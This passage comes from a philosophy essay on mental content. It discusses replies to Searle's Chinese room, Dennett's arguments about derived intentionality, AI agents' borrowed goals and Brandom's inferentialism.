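Fodor has trouble explaining why the man is the wrong kind of link. If the rules tell the man to write a certain symbol whenever the camera sends him the pattern that horses produce, then horses cause the symbol. Cows on dark nights may cause it only because horses do, so the symbol could meet the conditions of Fodor's later theory. The mechanism is also irrelevant under that theory. If the causal chain from protons to a physicist's symbol PROTON can pass through an assistant who reads a dial without understanding it, it is hard to see why the chain from horses can't pass through a man with a rule book. Fodor would have been more consistent if he had said that the symbol means "horse" even with Searle inside the robot, and that Searle doesn't know this because the symbol belongs to the robot, not to him.

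Georges Rey combined the robot and systems replies in this way, and Cole's questions fit the combination well. If we asked the robot what it could see, it might say "I see you!", while Searle, if we phoned him, would complain of seeing only the same four walls. If the robot smashed up much of Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty, since he would only have been following rules about symbols. These cases show that the robot's actions are not Searle's, but not that the robot has a mind of its own, because a runaway lorry can wreck a street without anyone having decided to do it.

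In 1991 Fodor proposed instead that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with nobody in between. On this definition, the man in the room isn't running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so his failure to understand is irrelevant. Searle called this perhaps the most "desperate" of all the criticisms of his argument, because it implies that setting out to carry out the program is what prevents the man from carrying it out. The definition also conflicts with the history of computing. During the Second World War, Turing wrote programs in English for human "computers", who followed them without needing to know what they were for. Fodor was free to define his terms more narrowly, but he needed a reason other than avoiding Searle's example.

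Tim Crane thinks that if the man memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese speakers, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. That seems likely. But he would do so by noticing what was around him when certain symbols came up and drawing conclusions, which he can do because he already has a mind. So we can't tell from Crane's example whether the same surroundings would give meaning to the symbols of a system that had no thoughts to begin with. Crane grants that if the outside world is needed, thinking is more than manipulating symbols.

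### Simulating a brain

Suppose next a program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that the computer understands the story, it may seem that we must also deny that she does.

Searle replaces the man's symbols with water pipes. Each pipe connection corresponds to a connection between nerve cells, and the man follows English instructions for which valves to open. The right Chinese answers come out, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand them. In his view, the program copies the order in which the cells fire but leaves out whatever it is about their firing that produces thought.

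This example relies less on what Searle could tell from the inside, since the man is only turning taps, and more on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. That feeling may not be a good guide. Leibniz remarked that if we enlarged a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walked around inside, we would find only parts pushing against one another. We would find the same inside a brain enlarged that way.

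Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. They agree with him that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they think this is because it uses the wrong kind of computation. On their view, a network that worked more like a brain might understand, even if none of its parts did, just as no single nerve cell in an English speaker's brain understands English.

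Zenon Pylyshyn asked what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced someone's brain cells with chips that responded to signals in the same way. He suggested that, on Searle's view, she would go on speaking as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle replied that he had never claimed to prove that chips couldn't produce meaning. He said experiments would have to determine whether chips had the necessary powers, and he denied only that running the right program would guarantee meaning.

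John Haugeland put a harder case to Searle, in which a coating stops a Chinese speaker's nerve cells from setting one another off, and a demon who knows only English stimulates each cell at the right moment. Searle accepted that she would still understand Chinese, because her cells would still have the right powers and just need some help. But then understanding can depend on a process that runs through someone who doesn't understand. The man inside the robot therefore can't be what prevents it from having thoughts, so Searle has to say that the robot lacks the right powers for some other reason.

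### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that there is a fact about which programs a thing is running. He gives up this assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), arguing that a computer's 1s and 0s are physical states that people treat as digits. In an example of Ned Block's, engineers let 4 volts stand for one digit and 7 volts for the other, but they could have used flowing water or cats pulling at leashes. A carburettor, by contrast, has to produce a particular physical effect, so it can't be made from just anything. Searle concludes that syntax, the formal structure of symbols, is not intrinsic to physics but exists only relative to someone who treats physical states as symbols.

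If so, almost anything could count as a computer. Searle writes that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

Suppose a simpler program makes a cursor blink by alternating between two states, ON and OFF. Over four seconds, the molecules of a wall pass through four different arrangements, w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄. If we label w₁ and w₃ ON and w₂ and w₄ OFF, the wall has gone through the program's states in the right order. With enough arrangements and labels, we could do the same for WordStar.

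The usual reply is that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone presses the letter K, a computer running WordStar puts a K on the screen, and it would have put up an H if she had pressed H. The labels we give to the wall's arrangements of molecules cover only the arrangements that actually occurred. A slight draught would have moved the molecules into other arrangements, for which we have no labels, whereas a computer would have kept running WordStar. A system runs a program only if its states cause one another as the program specifies, for the inputs it might have received as well as those it did, and ordinary walls do not meet this condition.

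Searle concedes that such a definition can probably exclude the wall. He thinks the deeper problem remains, because calling a physical state a computational state still assigns it a role from outside. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way.

A logic gate shows how much of this is right. Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts if both of its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts stands for 1, the gate computes "and", because its output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 4 volts stands for 1, the same gate computes "or". Physics doesn't settle which of these the gate computes, but as long as we use the same code for inputs and outputs, it does rule out "exactly one of the two", which the gate computes under neither code. So the causal structure of a system limits which programs it could be running,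 whether or not anyone interprets it.

As in the dispute over information, much about symbol processing doesn't depend on an observer. Dretske and Millikan could add that learning or natural selection may give a brain state its role, so that it needs no user. Searle himself says that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, so he would have to explain why brains can't process symbols just as objectively.

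On Searle's view, a person who consciously follows rules, like the man in the room, really carries out a program. An office computer only behaves as if it were following rules, and its users supply the interpretation. Searle thus makes both meaning and computation depend on minds. If he is right, nobody can explain the mind by saying that the brain computes, since "the brain is a digital computer" would have no clear sense until someone said who was using it.

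### Which powers of the brain?

Searle called his position biological naturalism. On this view, brain processes cause mental states, much as chemical processes in leaves cause photosynthesis. Mental states are as real as any other biological phenomenon and don't need a soul. Searle allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have them too, just as a substance other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But a computer model of photosynthesis doesn't make sugar, and he doesn't expect a computer model of thought to produce mental states.

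Critics complain that Searle never says which causal powers of the brain produce meaning. He writes that anything that thinks must have powers equal to the brain's, and calls this a trivial consequence of brains producing thought. This claim doesn't help determine whether silicon has these powers.

Searle can reasonably answer that a cause may be real before anyone knows how it works. People knew that plants needed light long before they knew the chemistry. But a chemist who wonders whether some other substance can carry out photosynthesis can check whether it makes sugar. Searle offers no comparable test for meaning. He rejects behaviour as a test, and says we credit dogs with beliefs partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He therefore has little basis for being confident that water pipes and Schank's computer lack the necessary powers.

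The analogy also leaves out what Dretske and Fodor were trying to explain. Even if we knew exactly how the brain causes thoughts, we might still not know why one of Mia's thoughts is about horses rather than about horses or cows. Fodor's causal links may be the wrong answer, but biological naturalism has no answer.

### Experience as the source of content

In later work, Searle connected content more closely with consciousness, holding that a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so. He wrote in 2010 that the Chinese room showed that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand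 no language.

Other philosophers, including Terry Horgan, Brian Loar and Uriah Kriegel, have developed the idea that experience is the source of content, which is now known as phenomenal intentionality. Horgan thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states that are about things by their nature and that there is something it is like to have.

Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, contrasts this approach with theories such as Dretske's, which start from information. A theory that starts from experience must describe how things appear to someone, explain how these appearances become experiences of objects, and then explain how thoughts get their contents from those experiences. The last step may differ from one concept to another. For example, a person may get her concept of a dog from meeting dogs and her concept of a seagull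 from picture books.

The first task is already difficult because it is hard to describe what seeing a blinking red light is like without mentioning a red light. But a description that mentions the light also says what the experience is about, which the theory was supposed to explain. One response, which Brandl finds in Brentano, is that experience is directed at objects by nature and that this needs no explanation. A philosopher who accepts this response has identified where aboutness is found, but has given up trying to explain it in terms of anything simpler.

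This approach does avoid some problems of causal theories. Error seems less mysterious, because an experience can present something that isn't there, as when mist looks like smoke. Swampman would also have thoughts from his first moment, if a duplicate of Davidson's brain would have the experiences Davidson had.

But experience doesn't seem to determine everything a thought is about. On a planet where some other substance looked and tasted exactly like water, people could have the same experiences as we do when they drink, yet their thoughts would be about that substance rather than water. The difference seems to come from what each group has encountered, as a causal theory would predict.

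In another case, someone asks a woman for the sum of 5 and 7. Her conscious experience is of understanding the question as "What is the sum of 10 and 14?", but she answers "12". If experience alone fixes content, she misunderstood the question and was right by luck. If this happened every time and she always gave the right answer, many people would say that she understood the questions and that the strange experience didn't matter. Horgan's side can reply that the case is barely imaginable, because someone who really had that experience would expect to say "24".

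Brandl examines two arguments, one by Kriegel and one by Jonathan Lowe, that theories based on information are deeply flawed. He concludes that both arguments are circular, but he leaves the choice between the two approaches open.

If content comes from experience, a creature might have thoughts about the world without being able to reason, and a machine might reason perfectly without having any such thoughts. Whether a machine could mean anything would then depend on whether it could be conscious. The Chinese room doesn't settle whether a machine could be conscious, because the only experience it describes is the man's.

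### Language models in the room

By the time Searle died in September 2025, people were arguing about programs very different from Schank's. In 2026 the writer Robert Wright discussed with the interviewer Yascha Mounk whether the Chinese room still shows that AI can't truly understand. Wright compares training a language model to evolution, because training keeps the changes to the network's connections that improve its predictions. He says that words are "gibberish symbols" to the network when training starts, but that a network that has become good at predicting them contains a representation of what they mean.

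Searle meant his argument to cover any program, however it was produced, and a man with a pencil could in principle do a language model's arithmetic. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and uses each in one multiplication and one addition for every token. At one operation per second, a single token would take him more than 6,000 years, and he could not learn from the numbers what the token meant.

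If Wright is correct, the man's instructions would track how thousands of words are related, rather than just list replies to match with questions. Searle could accept this and answer that a vector for "hamburger" is one more symbol, related to other symbols but not to hamburgers. The Churchlands and Andy Clark, who agreed with Searle about Schank's program but not about networks, would find the new case more favourable to their side.

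Cole's virtual minds have also become easier to picture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now mentions ChatGPT as an example. One network can answer as a cheerful student in one conversation and as a gloomy engineer in another. If anything in such a system understands, it may be the student or the engineer and not the network as a whole, much less the man with the pencil. Keshet's requirement that a state be meaningful for the subject that has it would then apply to these characters, but it isn't clear that either is a subject.

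## Dennett: whether human meaning is any less derived than a machine's

Searle, Fodor and Dretske disagreed about where meaning comes from, but all three thought people have original intentionality and a simple machine has only intentionality derived from people. Daniel Dennett was surprised to learn in 1985 that Fodor sided with Searle on this. Dennett and Fodor were discussing how a state could misrepresent something, and Dennett offered what he thought was an easy case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett argued that our own intentionality is derived too.

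### The coin tester that went to Panama

An American vending machine contains a device that responds to a coin's weight, thickness, diameter and material. When someone inserts a quarter (a 25-cent coin), the device goes into a state, Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal discs, called slugs, have the right properties to cause Q too. We say the device has then made a mistake, though physically it has done just what it does with a quarter.

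This is the disjunction problem again. The device responds to quarters or slugs, and nothing in its workings makes Q mean "quarter". According to Dennett, slugs count as mistakes only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

Now suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the U.S. quarter, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. In Panama, the machine's job is to collect quarter-balboas, so it accepts those correctly and accepts U.S. quarters by mistake. Before the move the reverse was true, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

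It isn't obvious when the meaning changes. Suppose the device has worked in the United States for ten years, and its counter stands at 1,435,792 when it receives its first quarter-balboa. Dennett thinks that what its state then means depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its acceptances were correct from the first coin, even if nobody reset the counter. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance meant nothing, but the state could acquire a new meaning as soon as someone noticed the machine was useful and started using it.

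People can give meaning to things they find and put to use, as well as to things they design. Addison Ellis imagines natural markings on a slab of rock that happen to match the layout of a town. The markings represent nothing until someone makes a stencil of them and gives it to a friend as a map.

Fodor, Searle and Dretske could accept all this, since they thought questions about what Q means were only about how best to talk about a machine. But Dennett applies the same rules to people.

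### Jones and the schmorse

Dennett imagines another planet with animals, which he calls schmorses, that only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. Someone takes Jones there without telling him, and he sees one. Does he falsely believe that he is seeing a horse, or correctly believe that he is seeing a schmorse? A believer in original intentionality will say that there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that if two interpretations fit a person's past and abilities equally well, nothing else makes one of them correct.

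Dennett adapts another example from Putnam. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible gas that sometimes explodes in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call it glug. They have made a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. Nothing they have done, or would now do, favours one meaning over the other, and Dennett concludes that there is no fact to discover about which meaning is right.

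This seems right about "glug", but it doesn't show that the word's meaning, or the belief it expresses, is derived. A road sign can have a derived meaning that is quite precise, because officials decided exactly what it would mean. And a creature's thoughts could be indefinite even if no one else gave them their content.

A thought's content can also depend on the thinker's surroundings without being borrowed. The terminology can make this hard to see, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives both "original" and "intrinsic" as synonyms for "underived". The move to Panama shows that Q's content doesn't depend only on what is inside the machine, so it is not intrinsic in that sense. The causal theories of Dretske and Fodor imply the same about our thoughts, but neither philosopher concluded that our thoughts get their content from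 someone else.

### A robot that keeps its owner alive

Dennett's main argument starts with a woman who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. She could install the capsule somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might later build a road there, and she can't count on her descendants to look after it. So she puts it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

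The owner will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans and learn from its errors. It may have to compete with robots that protect other sleepers, or form alliances with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century and do its owner no good. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. It will also monitor its internal states and be able to tell people what it takes those states to mean.

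Anyone who thinks that no artefact has original intentionality has to say that this robot only behaves as if it were planning and deciding. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described humans and other animals as "survival machines" for their genes, and Dennett argues that our position is therefore the same as the robot's:

1. If a design process shaped something to serve the interests of something else, its intentionality is derived, however well it plans.
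2. Natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes.
3. Therefore, our intentionality is derived.

Dennett calls our intentionality real, but says that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. In his view, what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

If we are sure that people have original intentionality, and accept that natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes, we should reject the argument's first premise instead of accepting its conclusion. The robot's origin would then be no reason to deny that it has original intentionality too. Dennett would have to give up his conclusion, but he would still have shown that being built for a purpose doesn't distinguish machines from people.

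Philosophers mostly ignored or dismissed the claim that we are survival machines. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says this dumbfounded him, because the biology behind the claim was not controversial. But his opponents can accept the biology and still reject the first premise, because they have theoretical reasons to do so.

### What Searle, Fodor and Dretske can reply

If Searle denies that the robot thinks, his reason is that running a program isn't enough, not that someone built the robot for a purpose. In his view, natural selection explains how we came to have brains with the right causal powers, but the brains themselves produce the meaning.

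Fodor wanted to explain error without what he called "Pop-Darwinian apparatus". If a thought gets its content from present causal laws, it doesn't matter what process built the brain. The coin tester seems to fail his conditions, because it responds to quarters and slugs through the same physical properties, so neither response depends on the other. But the robot might satisfy the conditions, so Fodor's theory doesn't support a general rule about artefacts. Dennett objects that the theory can't establish that Fodor's symbol means "horse" rather than "horse or similar-looking animal". He thinks Fodor could settle this only by introspection or by asking what the symbol is for.

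Dretske agreed with much of what Dennett said about the robot. He wrote to Dennett that people could create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it "at the moment of creation", because it would first have to learn something. He applied the same requirement to people and denied that anyone has innate concepts.

Dennett answers with the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The purpose of this behaviour is to remove competitors for its foster parents' attention, though the chick hasn't learned it and presumably has no idea why it does it. If trial and error during one animal's life can give a state a function that nobody assigned, then trial and error over the history of a species should too. This is a good objection to Dretske's restriction to learning, but it supports Millikan's view that evolved signals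 have content and doesn't show that this content is derived.

Dennett suspects that his opponents are really defending the idea that we know directly what we mean. Saul Kripke expressed this idea in discussing Wittgenstein, when he asked whether he didn't know, with fair certainty, that he meant addition by "plus". If our states are like the coin tester's, their meaning could change without our noticing. But as Dennett himself says, Dretske had already given up the idea of privileged access to our meanings and still believed in original intentionality. Defending that access therefore can't be the only reason to believe in original intentionality.

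### Whether natural selection has any meaning to lend

A designer can give a machine's state a meaning because she has something in mind, whereas natural selection has no mind, and genes can't reason or represent anything. Dennett admits that deriving our intentionality from that of genes looks embarrassing. He answers that selection responds to reasons without representing them. For example, it favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. Similarly, some enzymes correct errors in the making of proteins. They have no notion of an error, but selection favoured them because they remove errors. Whether such an explanation is true depends on how we describe what selection favoured, and Dennett takes this as a sign that selection itself has intentionality.

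But this is weak evidence, since the explanation of heart failure in mammals depends on description too. Hearts became common because selection favoured them for circulating blood. That doesn't show that anything represented the circulation of blood, and Dennett agrees that nothing did.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa (2005), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, reply that content can have a causal history without being derived from other content. A stop sign means "stop" because of what people think and intend, so its content derives from the content of their thoughts and intentions. Genes helped to produce our brains, but they had no content to pass on. Adams and Aizawa grant that human development may produce innate representations, but point out that these are not representations *for* the genes, which do not use them.

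They also argue that underived content would exist even if they were wrong about where it starts. They think language gets its content from thought, but if thought got its content from language instead, the content of language would be underived. Dennett ends the chain with natural selection, which he calls a "blind and unrepresenting source" of our ability to represent things. But Speaks uses "original intentionality" to mean aboutness that no other aboutness explains. By that definition, Dennett's own account of how our thoughts got their content implies that they have original intentionality.

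Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of what determines underived content. That is a serious gap in their view of the mind, but they don't need such a theory to deny that thoughts get their content from genes.

Dennett could answer that he never meant that natural selection has meanings of its own to pass on to our thoughts. Perhaps he meant only that what our thoughts mean depends on what they are for, and that when the evidence supports two accounts of what something is for, neither is the correct one. This is a substantial claim about how definite our thoughts are, but it no longer implies that their meaning is derived in the way a road sign's is.

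Dennett's argument also faces objections from biology. Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why an individual has a trait, because selection only eliminates individuals. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait, and her daughter inherits it. The animal's brother lacks the trait and dies. The daughter would have had the trait even if her uncle had lived. But Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, points out that selection might still explain why the trait is present in the population, which is all Dennett needs.

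Nanay objects that selection could help to explain our intentionality without making it derived. A shirt may be white partly because its owner didn't drip coffee on it this morning, but its whiteness is not derived from his care. Nanay thinks that a programmer's design is enough to explain why a program has its function, but doubts that the same is true of selection. The fact that past hearts pumped blood gives a heart beating today a function only if it belongs to the same type as those past hearts. If having the same function is what makes them the same type, the explanation is circular.

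Shape doesn't determine the type either, since a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent would group too many parts under one type. An eagle's wings share their ancestry with the forelegs of an ancient amphibian, yet we count wings and forelegs as different types, while counting the two animals' eyes as the same type. Nanay sees no way to explain this difference except by what selection favoured each part for, which appeals to function again.

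The circle may be avoidable, because what selection favoured in past forelimbs is a fact about how earlier animals survived, and we can state it before deciding what any present limb is for. Millikan's theory also needs some answer of this kind. Adams and Aizawa's reply seems more damaging to Dennett, because it works even if selection completely determines what our organs are for.

### Borrowed goals in AI agents

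An AI agent today is usually a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web, and see the results. The essay *Do AI Agents Have Minds?* (2026) argues that the sub-goals of these agents are meaningless apart from human aims. For example, if a woman asks an agent to book the cheapest train to a conference, it looks up the dates and then compares fares only because she wants to go.

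Dennett's robot is in the same position, since it looks for energy only because its owner wanted to wake up in 2401. Dennett would add that our goals serve our genes in the same way, so our goals would be meaningless too. Adams and Aizawa's distinction answers this, because an agent might borrow content from the woman's aims but not from genes, which have no content.

But why an agent has a goal is a separate question from what makes its states about anything. A courier may look for a street only because her employer told her to. Her goal comes from her employer, but the content of her thought about the street does not.

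The coin tester's state, by contrast, has the content that the machine's owners give it. A woman who uses an agent doesn't give its internal states content in this way. She doesn't know which of them keep track of fares, and probably no engineer chose them for that job, because training set the network's weights. The plan the agent writes in English may have derived meaning, as a photocopied sentence does. Whether its internal states have content depends on which theory of content is right. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey informational, causal and function-based theories, among others, and argue that language models meet key requirements of these theories. The fact that an agent works for someone does not rebut their argument.

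An agent's sub-goals can also stop serving human aims. If another robot persuaded Dennett's robot to abandon its mission, the new plans of Dennett's robot might do nothing for its owner, but we would still mention them to explain where it went. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) draws on Dennett's work and proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. This won't persuade Searle's side, who can reply that a description may be useful even if the system only behaves as if it had goals.

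*Desire homuncularism* gives a better reason to doubt that present systems have goals of their own. It suggests that language models may have complex models of the world but goals that remain "referentially thin", like those of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. On this view, they may lack a kind of caring that living things build up from many parts. In principle, a system could have or lack this caring whether or not someone built it to do a job.

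## Meaning as a place in a pattern of inferences

Dretske, Millikan, Fodor and Searle all allow that a creature could have states with content without ever reasoning with them. Robert Brandom denies this for conceptual content. His best-known example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person. *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* describes the two as sharing a reliable disposition to respond to red things in a particular way.

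In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom argues that the parrot doesn't have the concept of red because it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". He concludes that its words mean something only to the people who hear them. He thinks it explains nothing to say that people are aware of what they are saying and parrots aren't. On his view, which he takes from Wilfrid Sellars, to understand a concept is to be able to tell in practice what it follows from and what follows from it. A metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than most of us because she knows more of these connections. Nobody can have only one concept, on this view, because understanding a concept requires knowing how it connects to others.

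The parrot illustrates how a creature could label things without describing them. But its sound still carries information about red things, and a state in its brain might have the function of indicating them. Brandom can accept both points, since his claim is about concepts. The example therefore doesn't show that all content requires inference.

### Moves into language, within it and out of it

Sellars compared using language to playing a game and distinguished three kinds of move, which Brandom (2015) builds on in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*. A driver who sees a traffic light and judges "The light is red" moves from perception into language. When she infers "Cars have to stop", she moves within language. When she thinks "I shall stop" and brakes, she moves from language to action.

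The driver judges that the light is red without inferring it from anything else. Training has made her respond to red lights with that judgement, much as training made the parrot respond to red things with a sound. For Sellars and Brandom, her response counts as a judgement because she can infer other things from it. They agree with causal theorists that nobody could have concepts of observable things without responding reliably to them, but they deny that responding reliably is enough.

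The inferences that matter to meaning need not be logical ones. From "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" we can infer "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh", and Brandom holds that the content of "east" and "west" makes this a good inference. Some philosophers would say that the reasoner silently adds a premise beginning with "if", which makes the inference a logical one. Brandom asks what this adds, since the reasoner's supposed grasp of logic would show only in her telling good inferences from bad ones. Extra premises can also spoil everyday inferences, though they cannot spoil valid inferences in classical logic. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) gives the example of inferring from "It's a cat" that it has four legs. This is a good inference until we learn that the cat has lost a leg.

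### Commitments that other people keep track of

Brandom explains inference in terms of the commitments people hold one another to. Someone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment, and her listeners keep track of what else it commits her to and whether she is entitled to that commitment.

Suppose Anna says that a yacht, the *John B.*, is in the harbour. Ben believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, so he counts her as committed to the *John B.* being a sloop, whether or not she knows it. Other inferences give entitlement without commitment. A red sky at sunset entitles someone to expect fine weather but doesn't commit her to it, because she may also have noticed that the barometer is falling. Some claims also rule one another out. A man who says he will work in his office all day tomorrow and drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon is committed to both claims but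 entitled to neither.

When Anna asserts that the *John B.* is in the harbour, she also allows other people to repeat the claim and to refer doubters to her. If Ben replies that he saw the yacht leave this morning, she owes him a reason, perhaps that she saw it return. If she can't give one, her listeners stop treating her word as a reason to believe the claim. For Brandom, the content of a sentence is roughly how asserting it would change everyone's commitments and entitlements, whatever they were beforehand.

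A listener who knows that the parrot is reliable can infer from its sound that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading. But she can't ask the parrot to justify what it said. Brandom's account doesn't restrict commitments to humans, and he allows that a community of digital computers could have them if its practices had the right structure. This leaves open whether a language model's answers commit it to anything.

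### Causal roles in one head

Ned Block and Gilbert Harman developed versions of the theory in which the content of a mental symbol depends on its causal role, which includes what leads the thinker to use it, what it leads her to infer, and how it affects her actions. These versions don't require a community, so someone who had never met another person could have thoughts with content.

If a thought's role includes only what happens inside the thinker, thoughts about water and thoughts about its look-alike on another planet can have the same role. Chalmers (2021) says in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that Block and Harman treat a thought's role and its truth conditions as two kinds of content, and don't try to explain one by the other. Something other than the role then has to explain why a thought is about water.

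Brandom objects to defining beliefs by their causal roles. If a belief is whatever causes certain behaviour, he argues, nobody could have two beliefs that cause incompatible behaviour. Suppose a microbiologist infers from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria in a sample are *E. coli*, which a certain violet stain doesn't colour permanently. She then sees that they have stained purple. On Brandom's own account, she is committed to two incompatible claims and entitled to neither, just as someone can make two promises that she can't keep together. But his objection seems to overlook that causes often work against each other. Each belief may incline her towards a different treatment, and what she does may depend on which inclination is stronger.

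Bad reasoning is a more serious problem for the causal version. Suppose Mia knows that the street gets wet if it rains. She sees that the street is wet and concludes that it has rained, although someone may have washed the street. She reasons this way all the time. If every inference she is disposed to make helps determine what "if" means in her thoughts, then "if" means something that makes this inference a good one, so she has made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with bad inferences in place of wrong causes. Brandom avoids it by making content depend on the inferences people are entitled to make, but he then has to explain what entitles them.

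### How rules could fix the meaning of "and"

The theory works best for logical words. The logician Gerhard Gentzen defined each of them by a rule for introducing it into an argument and a rule for eliminating it. The rules for "and" are:

- Introduction: from P, together with Q, infer "P and Q".
- Elimination: from "P and Q", infer P, and from "P and Q", infer Q.

On the individual version of the theory, a symbol in someone's brain means "and" if accepting P and accepting Q lead her to accept the sentence that joins them with that symbol, and accepting that sentence leads her to accept each part. On Brandom's version, anyone committed to P and to Q is thereby committed to "P and Q", and anyone committed to "P and Q" is committed to each part.

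If a good inference never leads from a truth to a falsehood, these rules determine when "P and Q" is true, even though they don't mention truth. If P and Q are both true, "P and Q" must be true, or the introduction rule would lead from truths to a falsehood. If either P or Q is false, "P and Q" must be false, or the elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. This covers all four combinations of true and false for P and Q, so the rules fit only one meaning.

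Such rules are not instructions about what to believe. Someone may believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the street is wet, but then see that the street is dry. She shouldn't conclude that the street is wet. Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, takes from Harman the point that logic rules out keeping both premises while rejecting the conclusion, but doesn't determine which of the three she should change. A theory based on what people actually infer therefore can't assume that their thinking matches Gentzen's rules step by step.

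Not every pair of rules gives a word a meaning. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", which has an introduction rule like that of "or" and an elimination rule like that of "and". From "It is raining" we can infer "It is raining tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that we can infer that the moon is made of cheese. Nuel Belnap replied that the rules for a new logical word must not allow any new inferences among sentences that don't contain it. "And" passes this test, because splitting a sentence we joined with "and" only gives us back the parts.

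Brandom accepts Belnap's restriction for logical words but not for others, since a new scientific concept such as temperature is useful partly because it allows new inferences. Some words allow inferences that we should reject. Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. People applied it to someone because he was German, and inferred from it that he was cruel. A person who rejects this inference can't say that there are no Boche, because that would mean that there are no Germans. She can only refuse to use the word. Inferentialism explains well what is wrong with the word, but a theory based only on which people it refers to would not.

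### Can a mind have just one concept?

On Fodor's theory, a creature could in principle have the concept HORSE and no other. This view, called atomism, helps explain how people who agree about very little can still think about the same things. Someone who believes that stars are holes in the sky draws almost none of an astronomer's conclusions about them, yet both are thinking about stars.

Brandom argues against theories of this kind with an imaginary device that lights up when, and only when, something is "gleeb". Its owner would know which things were gleeb but would not know what she was saying about them when she called them that. Fodor could answer that she is ignorant only of what it is to be gleeb, since she can wonder what all these things have in common, and her question is about them.

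This answer seems right, but she can wonder about gleeb things only because she has many other concepts. So the device doesn't settle whether a creature could have only one concept. Dretske's bird may come closest to being such a creature, since it has a state that indicates monarch butterflies and makes it turn away. Fodor could call this state a concept, but for Brandom it isn't one, because the bird can't use it as a reason for anything.

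Another objection, which Chalmers traces to Fodor, Cummins and Bar Luzon, starts from the fact that it seems natural to say a person infers P from "P and Q" because she understands "and". If her understanding explains the inference, it can't consist in her making it. Chalmers replies that, for the inferences that define a concept, the disposition to infer comes before understanding, and more basic facts about her psychology explain that disposition. This conflicts with how we usually talk, but it is plausible for "and". If she had to understand a rule before she could reason in accordance with it, she could never start, because applying the rule would itself take reasoning.

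### If every inference counts

According to LePore (1998), almost all linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that inferences help make up the meanings of words, but they disagree about which ones. In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that the question of which ones has no good answer.

Mia's vet infers from "It's a dog" that chocolate is bad for it, but Mia doesn't. If every inference counts toward a word's meaning, "dog" means something different for each of them, and so does every word whose role involves "dog". When the vet says that dogs shouldn't eat chocolate and Mia says that they can, they then aren't disagreeing, because they aren't talking about the same thing.

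One reply is that their meanings are similar enough for them to understand each other. But to say that they share most of their inferences, we have to match some of Mia's sentences with some of the vet's, and on this theory no two of their sentences have quite the same meaning. Brandom replies instead that Ben can keep track of what follows from Anna's claim given her other beliefs and what follows from it given his own. On this view, communication requires people to move between these two perspectives, but their words don't need to have identical roles. This is a fair description of how people with different beliefs talk, but Brandom still has to explain how Ben recognises which claim of his corresponds to Anna's.

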